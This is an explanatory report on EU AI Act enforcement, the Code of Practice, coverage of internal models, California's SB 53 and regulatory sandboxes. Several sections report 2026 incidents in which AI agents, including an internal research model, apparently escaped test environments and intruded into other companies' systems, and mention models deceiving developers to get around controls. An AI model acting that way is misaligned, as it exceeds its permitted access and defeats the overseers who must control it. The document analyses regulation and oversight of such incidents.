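The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025.

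### From an industry test to legal evidence

A test for biological-weapons risk shows how a shared practice gains legal weight. Suppose several developers agree on a protocol for an "uplift study", which measures how much a model helps people who lack expertise. Volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as producing a pathogen. Half may use the internet and the model, and the other half only the internet. The protocol fixes the task, the time allowed and the scoring. At this point the protocol is a best practice, and a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

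One developer then writes the protocol into its safety framework. The developer promises to run the study whenever quicker tests suggest that a model may be dangerous, and sets its threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the uplift exceeds the threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place before release. The Code requires the developer to set this threshold before it knows the result.

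The Code also affects how the developer carries out the study. The evaluators need a version of the model with few safeguards, if one exists, and enough computing power, staff and time. An independent evaluator should test the model too, although Kodama and Chen note an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

Suppose 18 of 50 people succeed in the group with the model (36 per cent), compared with 10 of 50 in the other group (20 per cent). The measured uplift is 16 points, which is below the threshold. But the study is small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points, so the results are compatible with no uplift and with uplift far above the threshold. If the measured rates were the true ones, the developer would need roughly 940 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval down to 20 points.

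This model would pass if the protocol required only the measured figure to be below the threshold, but would fail under a stricter protocol that required the whole interval to be below it. The choice between these rules affects the outcome more than most details of the laboratory task, so a useful shared standard would have to specify which one applies.

Suppose the developer cautiously treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It trains the model to refuse certain questions, monitors use for suspicious patterns, and has outsiders try to defeat both measures. It combines the study with other evidence, such as how hard it is to obtain the necessary materials, and estimates the remaining risk. The developer then sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public may see very little of this because, according to CSET,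 signatories have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

The report now serves as evidence under Article 55. The uplift study helps show that the developer evaluated its model with a standardised, state-of-the-art method, and the safeguards and their tests help show that it reduced the risk. The Commission can still ask whether the volunteers resembled likely attackers, or whether an AI agent could have guided them better than the study's chatbot. If good evaluators had already switched to testing with agents, the protocol might no longer be state of the art, even though the developer signed the Code.

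#### If the developer has not signed the Code

A non-signatory can run the same study and submit the same report. It doesn't have to adopt the Code's thresholds procedure or deadlines, but it must explain how its own arrangements satisfy the Act. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the firm's measures with those in an adequate code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

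The Code therefore influences firms that rejected it. If Meta used a smaller uplift study than the Code's signatories, it would have to explain why the smaller one was enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, similarly infers from the AI Office's first requests that the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means.

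In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside experts. The requirement to use them comes from the Code. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that good internal testing satisfies the law, though Virkkunen's remark suggests that the Commission would be hard to persuade.

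#### If a harmonised standard appears

If the Commission later cited a harmonised standard for uplift studies, a developer that followed it would no longer have to defend the method, and the burden of proof would move to the Commission. This presumption of conformity would cover the evaluation but not the safeguards, unless the standard dealt with those too.

The Code's position would then be less clear, because providers may rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published" and the Act does not specify what happens if that standard covers a single duty. On a strict reading, one narrow standard would end the Code's role altogether. It makes more sense to read the phrase duty by duty, so that providers could still rely on the Code for every duty the standard leaves out. Otherwise, a standard covering only uplift studies would remove an accepted way for developers to show that their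 cybersecurity is adequate.

The new standard would remain voluntary, but a developer that used a better test instead would lose the presumption of conformity. This adds to the risk, described earlier, that a harmonised standard keeps an outdated test in use.

### Do the duties reach models in internal use?

The intrusions of summer 2026 happened during testing, and one of the models involved was never on sale. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the Act does not cover such models, developers can ignore even a well-designed standard for test environments without breaking EU law.

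Several provisions favour the view that it doesn't cover them:

- Article 2(1) applies the model rules to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

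Huijts concludes from the Act's scope that it may not cover incidents in controlled tests. AI Frontiers had identified the same problem a year earlier and called it crucial for loss of control, because internal use by developers is an important source of that risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also told the press in October that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

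Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Recital 97, which explains the exception for purely internal processes, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. She considers the question especially important where AI systems help build their successors, since much of that work happens inside the company.

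The Commission has defended the wider reading in general terms. Virkkunen said in October that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models, Arab48 reported. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count that life cycle from the start of the main training run. Officials have not published a detailed answer to the critics, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

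The Commission's case is strongest if the model was already on the market when the developer tested it. The exemptions concern activity before release, and a provider's duties continue after release, so a developer could not avoid those duties by describing new tests on a commercial model as research.

The Act is harder to apply to a model that is still in development but that the developer intends to release. On the Commission's life-cycle reading, the developer must manage the model's risks during training. On the critics' reading, the duties begin on the day of release, and the developer then has to show that it assessed the risks properly. On either reading, it needs records from the testing period. If an agent causes harm before release, only the Commission's reading would make the lack of safeguards an infringement at that point.

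A model its developer never intends to release is the hardest case for the Commission. Recital 97 helps the Commission, but a recital explains a law's articles and cannot create a duty that the articles exclude. The Commission might argue that an internal model is essential to a commercial service, for example because it writes code for the service or trains its next version. This argument becomes weaker the further the model's work is from any product.

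Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes to the open internet does not meet this definition, because the escape is neither planned nor a trial of a finished system.

No court had ruled on this by December 2026. The outcome will probably depend on which models were involved in each incident, and on whether judges give more weight to the word "development" in Article 55 or to the express exemptions in Articles 2 and 3.

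### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office got its enforcement powers two days after Anthropic disclosed its incidents. Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the intrusions before telling the public, according to Financial Express, which cited Reuters. The Commission had added 38 people to the AI Office. By November, Virkkunen had acknowledged that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, ECO reported. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

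The Commission can first request documents, then evaluate the model itself, and finally restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, as Mondaq explains, even if nobody has shown that its model is unsafe.

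An implementing regulation has governed these procedures since 10 August. It covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power to evaluate models applies before release, but that would depend on how the dispute over internal testing is resolved.

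The information requests of late August went to only some developers because the Commission was already in close contact with others, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

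The Commission also wants to depend less on what companies tell it. In September, it said it was preparing its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would be technical sandboxes, not regulatory ones, and officials could use them to repeat a developer's tests.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The experts also discussed how well people can monitor advanced models and what happens when AI systems improve themselves. Uuk reports that the Commission, in follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those claims are right, a safeguard that was state of the art for one model may be inadequate for the next.

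ECO dates the follow-up questions to 6 November, but Bloomberg reported that the Commission contacted the firms in October. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined any model provider under the Act or announced that one had broken it.

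The Code has therefore not yet been tested as a defence in enforcement proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. If the Commission opens proceedings, they can point to the measures they followed, and the Commission will have to decide whether a signatory that suffered such an incident failed to apply the Code or whether the Code's requirements were too weak. If the requirements were too weak, other signatories with similar test environments would have reason to go beyond them.

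Pressure may also come from other firms. Under Article 89(2), a company that builds products on a model (a "downstream provider") can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. It could complain, for example, that the model's provider had withheld test results it needed to make its own product safe. Mondaq expects such complaints to become more important.

### California's SB 53

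California's SB 53 gives shared standards legal weight differently, through a disclosure requirement. Large frontier developers must describe in their published frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but they don't have to adopt any particular one. A developer could explain that it uses NIST's guidance on benchmark tests and its own method for biological risks.

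Suppose the developer in the earlier example promises to follow the industry protocol for uplift studies, then skips the study to release a model sooner. California authorities would only need to show that it broke its promise, while EU authorities would have to consider whether the rest of its evidence still met Article 55. But if the developer had promised only to "consider relevant industry practices", skipping the study would not obviously break its framework. California's SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely, although readers can compare the published frameworks and see who has promised less.

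Following a standard also protects a developer less in California than in the EU. SB 53 creates no general presumption that a firm using a recognised test has managed its risks properly. It mainly requires developers to disclose their practices and keep to them, while Article 55 also requires the practices to be good enough.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal models. Kodama and Chen explain that it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold, whether or not they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An internal research model such as the one involved in the Hugging Face intrusion could therefore come under the law.

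Incident reporting is narrower in some respects. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include injuries caused by loss of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not automatically fit these categories, whereas a signatory to the EU Code would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

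The penalties are also much smaller than in the EU. For the most valuable developers, bad publicity and customer demands may matter more than the fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to the Californian law but requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

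## How does an AI Act sandbox work?

A firm applies to a national authority to join an AI Act sandbox. If accepted, it agrees on a plan with the authority and carries out the project under its supervision. The authority then documents what the firm did and what both sides learned. These documents give the firm official evidence about its system, but this evidence carries less legal weight than compliance with a harmonised standard.

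Articles 57 to 59 of the Act contain the basic rules. The Commission added common procedures in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, adopted on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the recitals, which explain the purpose of those procedures. The Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), goes through the practical details article by article. The Commission revised the draft before adopting it, so its deadlines and criteria may differ from the final ones.

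### Applying for a place

Suppose a firm with twelve employees and an annual turnover of €2 million has built software for pedestrian crossings. A camera monitors the crossing, and the software holds cars at a red light until slow walkers have reached the other side. The Act treats safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so the software will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure, and the firm doesn't know whether its software is accurate enough.

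The firm can apply because it has not yet put the software on the market. The draft also admitted systems already on sale if their providers planned to modify them substantially, and the Greek business site Newmoney reports a similar condition in the final regulation. A firm therefore can't use a sandbox just to get reassurance about an unchanged product. Applicants may bring in partners, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*, so the firm could apply together with the city that owns the crossings. A company from outside the EU needs an authorised representative in the EU to take responsibility for its participation.

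Sandboxes are open to providers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones. FARI, a Brussels AI institute, noted in 2025 that this fits poorly with one of the sandboxes' main aims, helping participants comply with the Act. A firm whose system has almost no duties under the Act has little to gain from such help.

The draft listed five criteria for choosing among eligible projects:

- whether the firm needs the sandbox because of a particular regulatory or practical difficulty;
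- how much authorities could learn from the project, and how useful that would be to the rest of the sector;
- how far the project serves the public interest and EU policy;
- how mature and economically viable the proposal is;
- how innovative the system is.

The crossing software would do well on the first criterion, since the firm has an unresolved legal question and no street of its own to test on. It could count as innovative without being a new kind of AI, because the final recitals also accept a new use for existing technology or a new way of protecting people's rights or safety. Authorities may consider how many projects they have the staff to supervise, and may concentrate on certain sectors, such as hospitals, for a time, so a good proposal can fail for either reason.

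Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. The authority must tell applicants its decision within three months. Rejected firms can appeal under the usual rules for administrative decisions, with the right to be heard, see their file and receive reasons.

Three months could be a long wait for the first applicants. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and the firm applies at once, it may not get an answer until 2 November, a month before the requirements for the crossing software apply on 2 December. After that, the firm could still use the sandbox, but it could not sell the software unless it already complied. The Commission encourages countries to run pilot projects before they have formally designated their authorities, which would help firms be ready on time.

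### What it costs

SMEs take part free of charge, except for exceptional costs. The draft defined these as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. If the crossing firm changed its camera halfway through and the authority had to hire a closed test site again, the authority might charge the firm for the second hire. It would have to warn the firm in advance that such costs could arise. The final regulation applies the same terms to public bodies, so a city that developed its own software would not pay either.

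Other participants may have to pay a fee. The draft called for a "proportionate" fee, while the final recitals allow authorities to charge the actual cost of their services. Authorities must announce the fee before participation starts. A large company can enter a national sandbox on these terms, but it has no priority.

Although participation is free, the crossing firm still has to pay its engineers while they prepare tests, answer the authority's questions and keep records. The firm has twelve employees, so losing two of them to this work will affect it more than saving a fee.

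### The sandbox plan

Once the authority accepts the firm, the two agree on the sandbox plan. *Chapter VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the July 2026 amendments to Article 57 added an explicit requirement that appropriate safeguards be in place. Under the draft regulation, the plan also had to cover the legal requirements under examination, any use of personal data and, if the risks called for it, a procedure for serious incidents.

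For the crossing software, the plan might allow eight months and limit the testing to whether the software detects slow pedestrians reliably enough to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. The firm would begin with recorded footage, move to a closed site with volunteers, and finish at two real crossings. A city engineer could switch the lights back to their normal cycle at any time. The firm would have to report every case in which the lights changed while someone was still on the road.

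Authorities are supposed to use common templates from the AI Board. Under the draft, they were only asked to take the templates into account, but the final recitals permit changes only where a project's needs make them strictly necessary. The templates should make it easier for an authority in one country to understand a report from another. Article 58 also requires participation to have the same legal effects throughout the Union, so the crossing firm can present its results in Austria even if it carried out the project in Portugal.

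### Using personal data

The city has kept several months of camera footage to manage its traffic, and the firm would like to train its software on that footage. People in the footage may be recognisable. Data protection law limits the use of personal data for new purposes, so the firm can't assume that the city is allowed to share it.

Article 59 gives participants in this situation a legal basis to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop, train and test systems that serve a substantial public interest. The permitted fields are public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public administration. The crossing software has a good case under transport safety. A company with a CV-sorting tool would probably not qualify and would need another legal basis.

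The conditions are strict even for systems that qualify:

- The firm must need the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose.
- It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
- It may not use the processing to make decisions about the people in the data.
- It must delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period expires.

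The protected environment here is a technical sandbox inside a regulatory one. The firm would also have to show why footage with blurred faces was not enough. That might be hard, because the software needs data on how people move, not on who they are. If blurring leaves their movements visible, the firm could not use the original footage under Article 59.

To test whether the software discriminates against wheelchair users, the firm also has to label them in the footage, and information about disability belongs to the "special categories" of data that EU law protects most strongly. The Act has a separate rule for this, which applies both inside and outside a sandbox. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), firms may process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The July amendments extended this rule to all AI systems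 and models.

The national data protection authority takes part in any project that uses personal data and supervises how that data is used. The amendments also required the Commission to include detailed rules on the authority's role in the implementing regulation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. An early answer about the footage could save a small firm from training its software on data it later has to delete, though the firm may see the authority as one more official to satisfy.

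### Testing and suspension

During the project, the authority explains what it expects, helps the firm identify risks and checks whether the safeguards work. It does not design the product, and the firm must still comply with any law the sandbox does not cover.

Suppose the recorded footage shows 1,000 people crossing, 50 of them in wheelchairs or with walking frames. The software holds the red light long enough for 40 of these 50 and for 945 of the other 950. Its overall success rate is 98.5 per cent, but its rate for the people who most need extra time is only 80 per cent. An authority that asked only for the overall rate would miss this. The firm might respond by adding a second sensor, or by making the software extend the red light whenever its confidence is low.

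Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development or testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the tests or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. The draft also allowed suspension when a firm breached the plan's conditions or gave good reasons for wanting to stop. In this case, the authority would probably let the firm continue testing on recordings, where nobody can get hurt, but not at the real crossings until the software had improved.

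If a project includes real-world testing, the authority and the firm must specifically agree on the terms and safeguards. Tests of systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, must also involve the authority responsible for those products, so they may take longer to arrange.

The length of a project should match its complexity, and the authority can extend it. Under the draft, the firm and the authority had to agree on any extension at least 30 days before the planned end, so a firm that discovered a problem in the last two weeks would have had to finish with the results it had.

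### Written proof and exit report

At the end of the project, the authority can produce two documents about the crossing software. The written proof confirms which activities the firm carried out successfully. The exit report describes the activities, their results and the lessons. The draft gave the authority two months after the project ended to deliver the exit report, which had to include any serious incidents and any tests or good practices that others could repeat.

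| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | What the firm can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | The firm and the authority together | Aims, tests, safeguards and end date | Showing that it kept to the agreed conditions |
| Written proof | The authority, at the firm's request | Activities the firm completed successfully | Evidence in later checks |
| Exit report | The authority | Activities, results and lessons | Evidence in later checks, with more detail |

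Neither document is an approval. Completing the project does not give the firm the right to sell the software or a presumption of conformity. The firm still has to carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the software meets the Act's requirements.

Two kinds of body may later read the exit report: market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess certain products before sale. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, both must take the exit report and the written proof "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Act does not define either phrase. At a minimum, an official should not ignore the report or make the firm repeat a sound test without a reason. But the official can still ask for more evidence or conclude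 that the system breaks the law.

If the improved software succeeds for 49 of 50 wheelchair users in the final test, the exit report would be good evidence that the firm had found a serious weakness and largely corrected it. But with only 50 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to almost 100 per cent. A market surveillance authority could accept the test as well designed and still ask for a larger one. It would also have reason to discount the report if the firm had retrained the software after leaving the sandbox.

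The time saved depends on the type of system. The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in listed uses, including road traffic, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The crossing firm therefore has no notified body (an outside assessor) to wait for, and its report will mainly help if an authority inspects the software later. A firm whose medical device needs a notified body could save more time, because that body might accept some of the sandbox tests instead of repeating them.

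The firm can combine the exit report with a harmonised standard. EN 18286 would cover its quality management, but no cited standard covers its accuracy tests yet. For accuracy, the firm has to prove compliance, using the exit report as part of its evidence.

### Protection from fines, and its limits

A firm may worry that an authority will punish it for a weakness it admits. Article 57 therefore rules out administrative fines for infringements of the AI Act if the firm keeps to the sandbox plan and terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small firms. The crossing firm's maximum would be €60,000, about one employee's annual salary.

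The protection depends on the firm's conduct. If the authority tells the firm that the planned tests are adequate and later changes its mind, the firm is not fined for having followed the earlier advice. If the firm installs the software at a third crossing that is not in the plan, without telling the authority, it can no longer claim to have followed the plan.

The protection from fines may not cover every firm in a sandbox. The sentence on liability refers to "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines refers only to prospective ones. A firm that enters with a substantially modified version of a product already on sale may count as a provider and so not be covered, although it would make little sense to invite such firms in and then deny them protection.

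Protection under other laws is narrower, because it applies only if the authority responsible for the other law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply. For example, the crossing firm is protected from data protection fines only if the data protection authority takes part in the supervision and advises the firm on the footage.

None of this protects the firm from claims by people it harms. If the software turns the lights green for cars too early and a driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can seek compensation from the firm under ordinary liability law. The sandbox plan will be useful evidence of the firm's precautions, but it is not a defence in itself. The firm should arrange insurance before testing on a real street, since one serious injury could cost it far more than the highest fine.

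The Act does not exempt participants from its requirements either. To support innovation, authorities may use whatever discretion the law already gives them, but they keep their powers to supervise and correct. For example, an authority can accept one of several reasonable ways to measure accuracy, but it cannot excuse the firm from the accuracy requirement.

### Confidentiality and publication

An exit report can reveal how a product works and where it fails. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The full report can become public only if the authority and the firm both explicitly agree, and the Commission and the AI Board also need the firm's agreement to see it.

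The draft also let authorities publish key findings if they left out confidential details. The firm would be asked to identify confidential information in the sandbox plan, and the rest would be presumed open to disclosure. The crossing firm would therefore have to consider publication before it had any results. It might mark its source code and sensor design as confidential but not its success rates, and regret it if the first figures were poor.

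Firms have an understandable reason to refuse to let a report be published if it describes failures, but those failures may be what other developers most need to know about. Annual reports partly make up for this. Each authority must report to the AI Office and the Board on results, incidents and lessons learned, and must publish the report or an abstract online. These reports do not require participants' consent, but a summary of a year's projects is unlikely to give enough detail for another firm to repeat a test.

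When authorities publish an exit report or written proof, they must use an official EU language. The final recitals encourage them to choose one that many firms in other countries can read.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor changed

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and may open an AI sandbox for those institutions. The Commission consulted it on the draft regulation in February 2026, and it replied on 6 March. The final recitals reflect only some of its comments.

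The clearest change is that the final recitals say bodies supervising fundamental rights should also be involved, as appropriate, when a project raises issues within their remit. The draft recitals mentioned only data protection authorities. The EDPS had pointed out that a sandbox authority could suspend a project because of a risk to fundamental rights, yet had no clear instructions about consulting the bodies that specialise in them. In the crossing project, the change could bring in an equality body with experience of disability discrimination.

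The EDPS also doubted that authorities could judge whether a proposal was economically viable, a criterion that does not appear in the Act. The final recitals discuss a proposal's maturity but not its viability. The draft referred only to national law for appeals. The EDPS wanted the text to make clear that EU institutions could challenge the EDPS's own selection decisions, and the final recitals refer to "Union or national" procedures.

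The EDPS had asked for a recital explaining that participants still need a valid legal basis under data protection law when Article 59 does not apply. This was the suggestion most relevant to small firms, but the Commission did not adopt it, and none of the 26 final recitals explains the requirement. The requirement still applies, but a firm with a recruitment tool could read the sandbox rules, see that a data protection authority will be involved, and wrongly conclude that it may use personal data.

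The EDPS recommended sandboxes for particular technologies as well as for sectors. Its example was the tendency of language models to invent facts, which matters in many industries. Testing in a healthcare sandbox might reveal the false statements but not their cause. The final recitals mention only sector-specific sandboxes.

### The Council recommendation of December 2026

Authorities also run sandboxes under laws other than the AI Act, in areas such as energy, transport and financial services, often under national rules that differ widely. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation to bring these rules closer together. EU governments agreed on the text on 4 December.

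The Brussels Times reports that the recommendation sets out minimum elements for a common framework. It advises countries to set clear conditions for taking part, including who is liable, who owns the resulting intellectual property and how a firm can bring its product to market afterwards. Countries should also have procedures for stopping harmful experiments and, for cross-border sandboxes, agree on how their authorities will share responsibility. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, which could make sandboxes in different countries easier to compare.

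Unlike Regulation 2026/2487, the recommendation is not binding. A country that ignores it breaks no law, and a firm cannot use it to demand a place in a sandbox. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) still describes the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, rather than just administrative coordination, and suggests it could help build a shared European culture of innovation. Much will depend on whether governments change their own laws, because many authorities cannot relax a legal requirement unless national legislation allows it.

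The recommendation also describes a broader kind of sandbox than the AI Act does, because it recognises temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The crossing firm might need one if national road law requires traffic lights to follow a fixed cycle. The AI sandbox can help the firm show that its software is accurate, but it cannot suspend road law, so the firm would need a separate exemption from the transport ministry. The recommendation encourages the government to create a procedure for granting such exemptions but does not oblige it to.

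## What have regulatory sandboxes achieved so far?

Regulatory sandboxes have helped young firms raise money and helped firms and authorities work out how to apply unclear rules. There is much less evidence that they make products safer or rules better. The longest record comes from finance, where regulators began running sandboxes in 2016. The EU's experience with sandboxes under the AI Act comes almost entirely from one Spanish pilot, which ended in June 2026.

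### The UK's financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first firms a year later. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines.

A firm that enters the FCA's sandbox receives a restricted authorisation and tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months. A case officer helps it design the test, add safeguards and complete the paperwork. At the end, the firm writes a report on the test and often applies for permanent authorisation. Around 50 countries had copied the scheme by 2020.

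*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, examined whether admission to the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise capital. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The researchers looked these firms up in a commercial database of investment deals and excluded large firms and those with missing data, which left 56 in the main sample.

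The FCA chooses firms with promising products, and these firms might have raised more money even without the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that the FCA admitted later. The FCA had judged both groups worth admitting, and their fundraising had followed similar trends before entry. The researchers also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location.

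Both comparisons gave almost the same result. Firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering a sandbox, or roughly $700,000 more for an average deal. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter, normally about 6 per cent, rose by about 3 percentage points.

The 15 per cent figure is the less certain of the two. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The percentage therefore combines the effect of firms starting to raise money with the effect of firms raising more, and it depends partly on the unit of currency. However, the researchers found similar effects with methods designed for data with many zeros.

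Smaller and younger firms gained the most, and more of the money came from new and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law or financial regulation gained less from entering the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that admission reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that the case officers' advice reduced the cost of dealing with regulation. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

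None of this is evidence of safety. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, but a test took six months, so the first investors were reacting to the FCA's decision to admit a firm before its test results were known. A profitable product, such as a loan with hidden charges, can also be bad for customers. According to the 2020 paper, it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

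Extra funding is also not evidence that the rules improved. To show that, researchers would have to find a rule that the FCA changed because of a test, then check whether the new rule worked better. Ahern notes that little empirical research exists on whether sandboxes work, and that policymakers disagree about whether sandboxes have increased competition.

### How Spain chose twelve AI systems

Spain created the legal basis for its AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The first call for applications, in December 2024, was open to high-risk systems that were already on the market or fairly advanced in development.

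Officials scored each proposal out of 100 points, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025). Proposals could earn up to 30 points for social or business impact, 25 for the types of organisation involved, 20 for innovation and 10 for the quality of the technical description. Transparency, maturity and respect for Spain's charter of digital rights were worth up to 5 points each. Every application had to include at least one small firm or start-up. These criteria were better suited to supporting small firms than to finding the most dangerous systems.

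The government received 44 applications and selected 12 systems. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) describes them individually:

| Field | Provider | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Assesses people's credit risk from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | A Galician research foundation | Processes transcripts of emergency calls |
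| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks job applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport networks |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data traffic in the remote management of electricity distribution |
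| Machinery | Airbus | Answers operators' questions about work instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated telephone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases |

The call also covered education, law enforcement and migration, but none of the 12 systems came from those fields. The Airbus assistant runs on Google's Gemini, but the high-risk requirements that Airbus worked through apply only to the assistant.

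### How the Spanish projects worked

Work began in April 2025. Officials had planned five phases over 12 to 13 months: training, diagnosis, adaptation, self-assessment, and monitoring after release. Participation was free. In June, the government appointed 40 independent experts to advise the firms. Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA), its data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency were also involved.

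AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025) explains the diagnosis, in which firms filled in a spreadsheet for each of 12 requirements, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They rated the difficulty of each suggested measure and recorded whether they had already implemented and documented it.

For example, a firm's recruitment software might already log every ranking but have no written explanation of how the log worked. The firm would mark the measure as implemented but not documented, and the spreadsheet would add the missing documentation to the firm's adaptation plan. The firm could also mark a measure as unnecessary or propose one of its own, which officials then accepted or rejected.

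After adapting their systems, the firms assessed themselves and went through a simulated conformity assessment. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the tests covered documentation, human oversight, robustness, error rates and demographic bias. AESIA has not published the results for individual systems.

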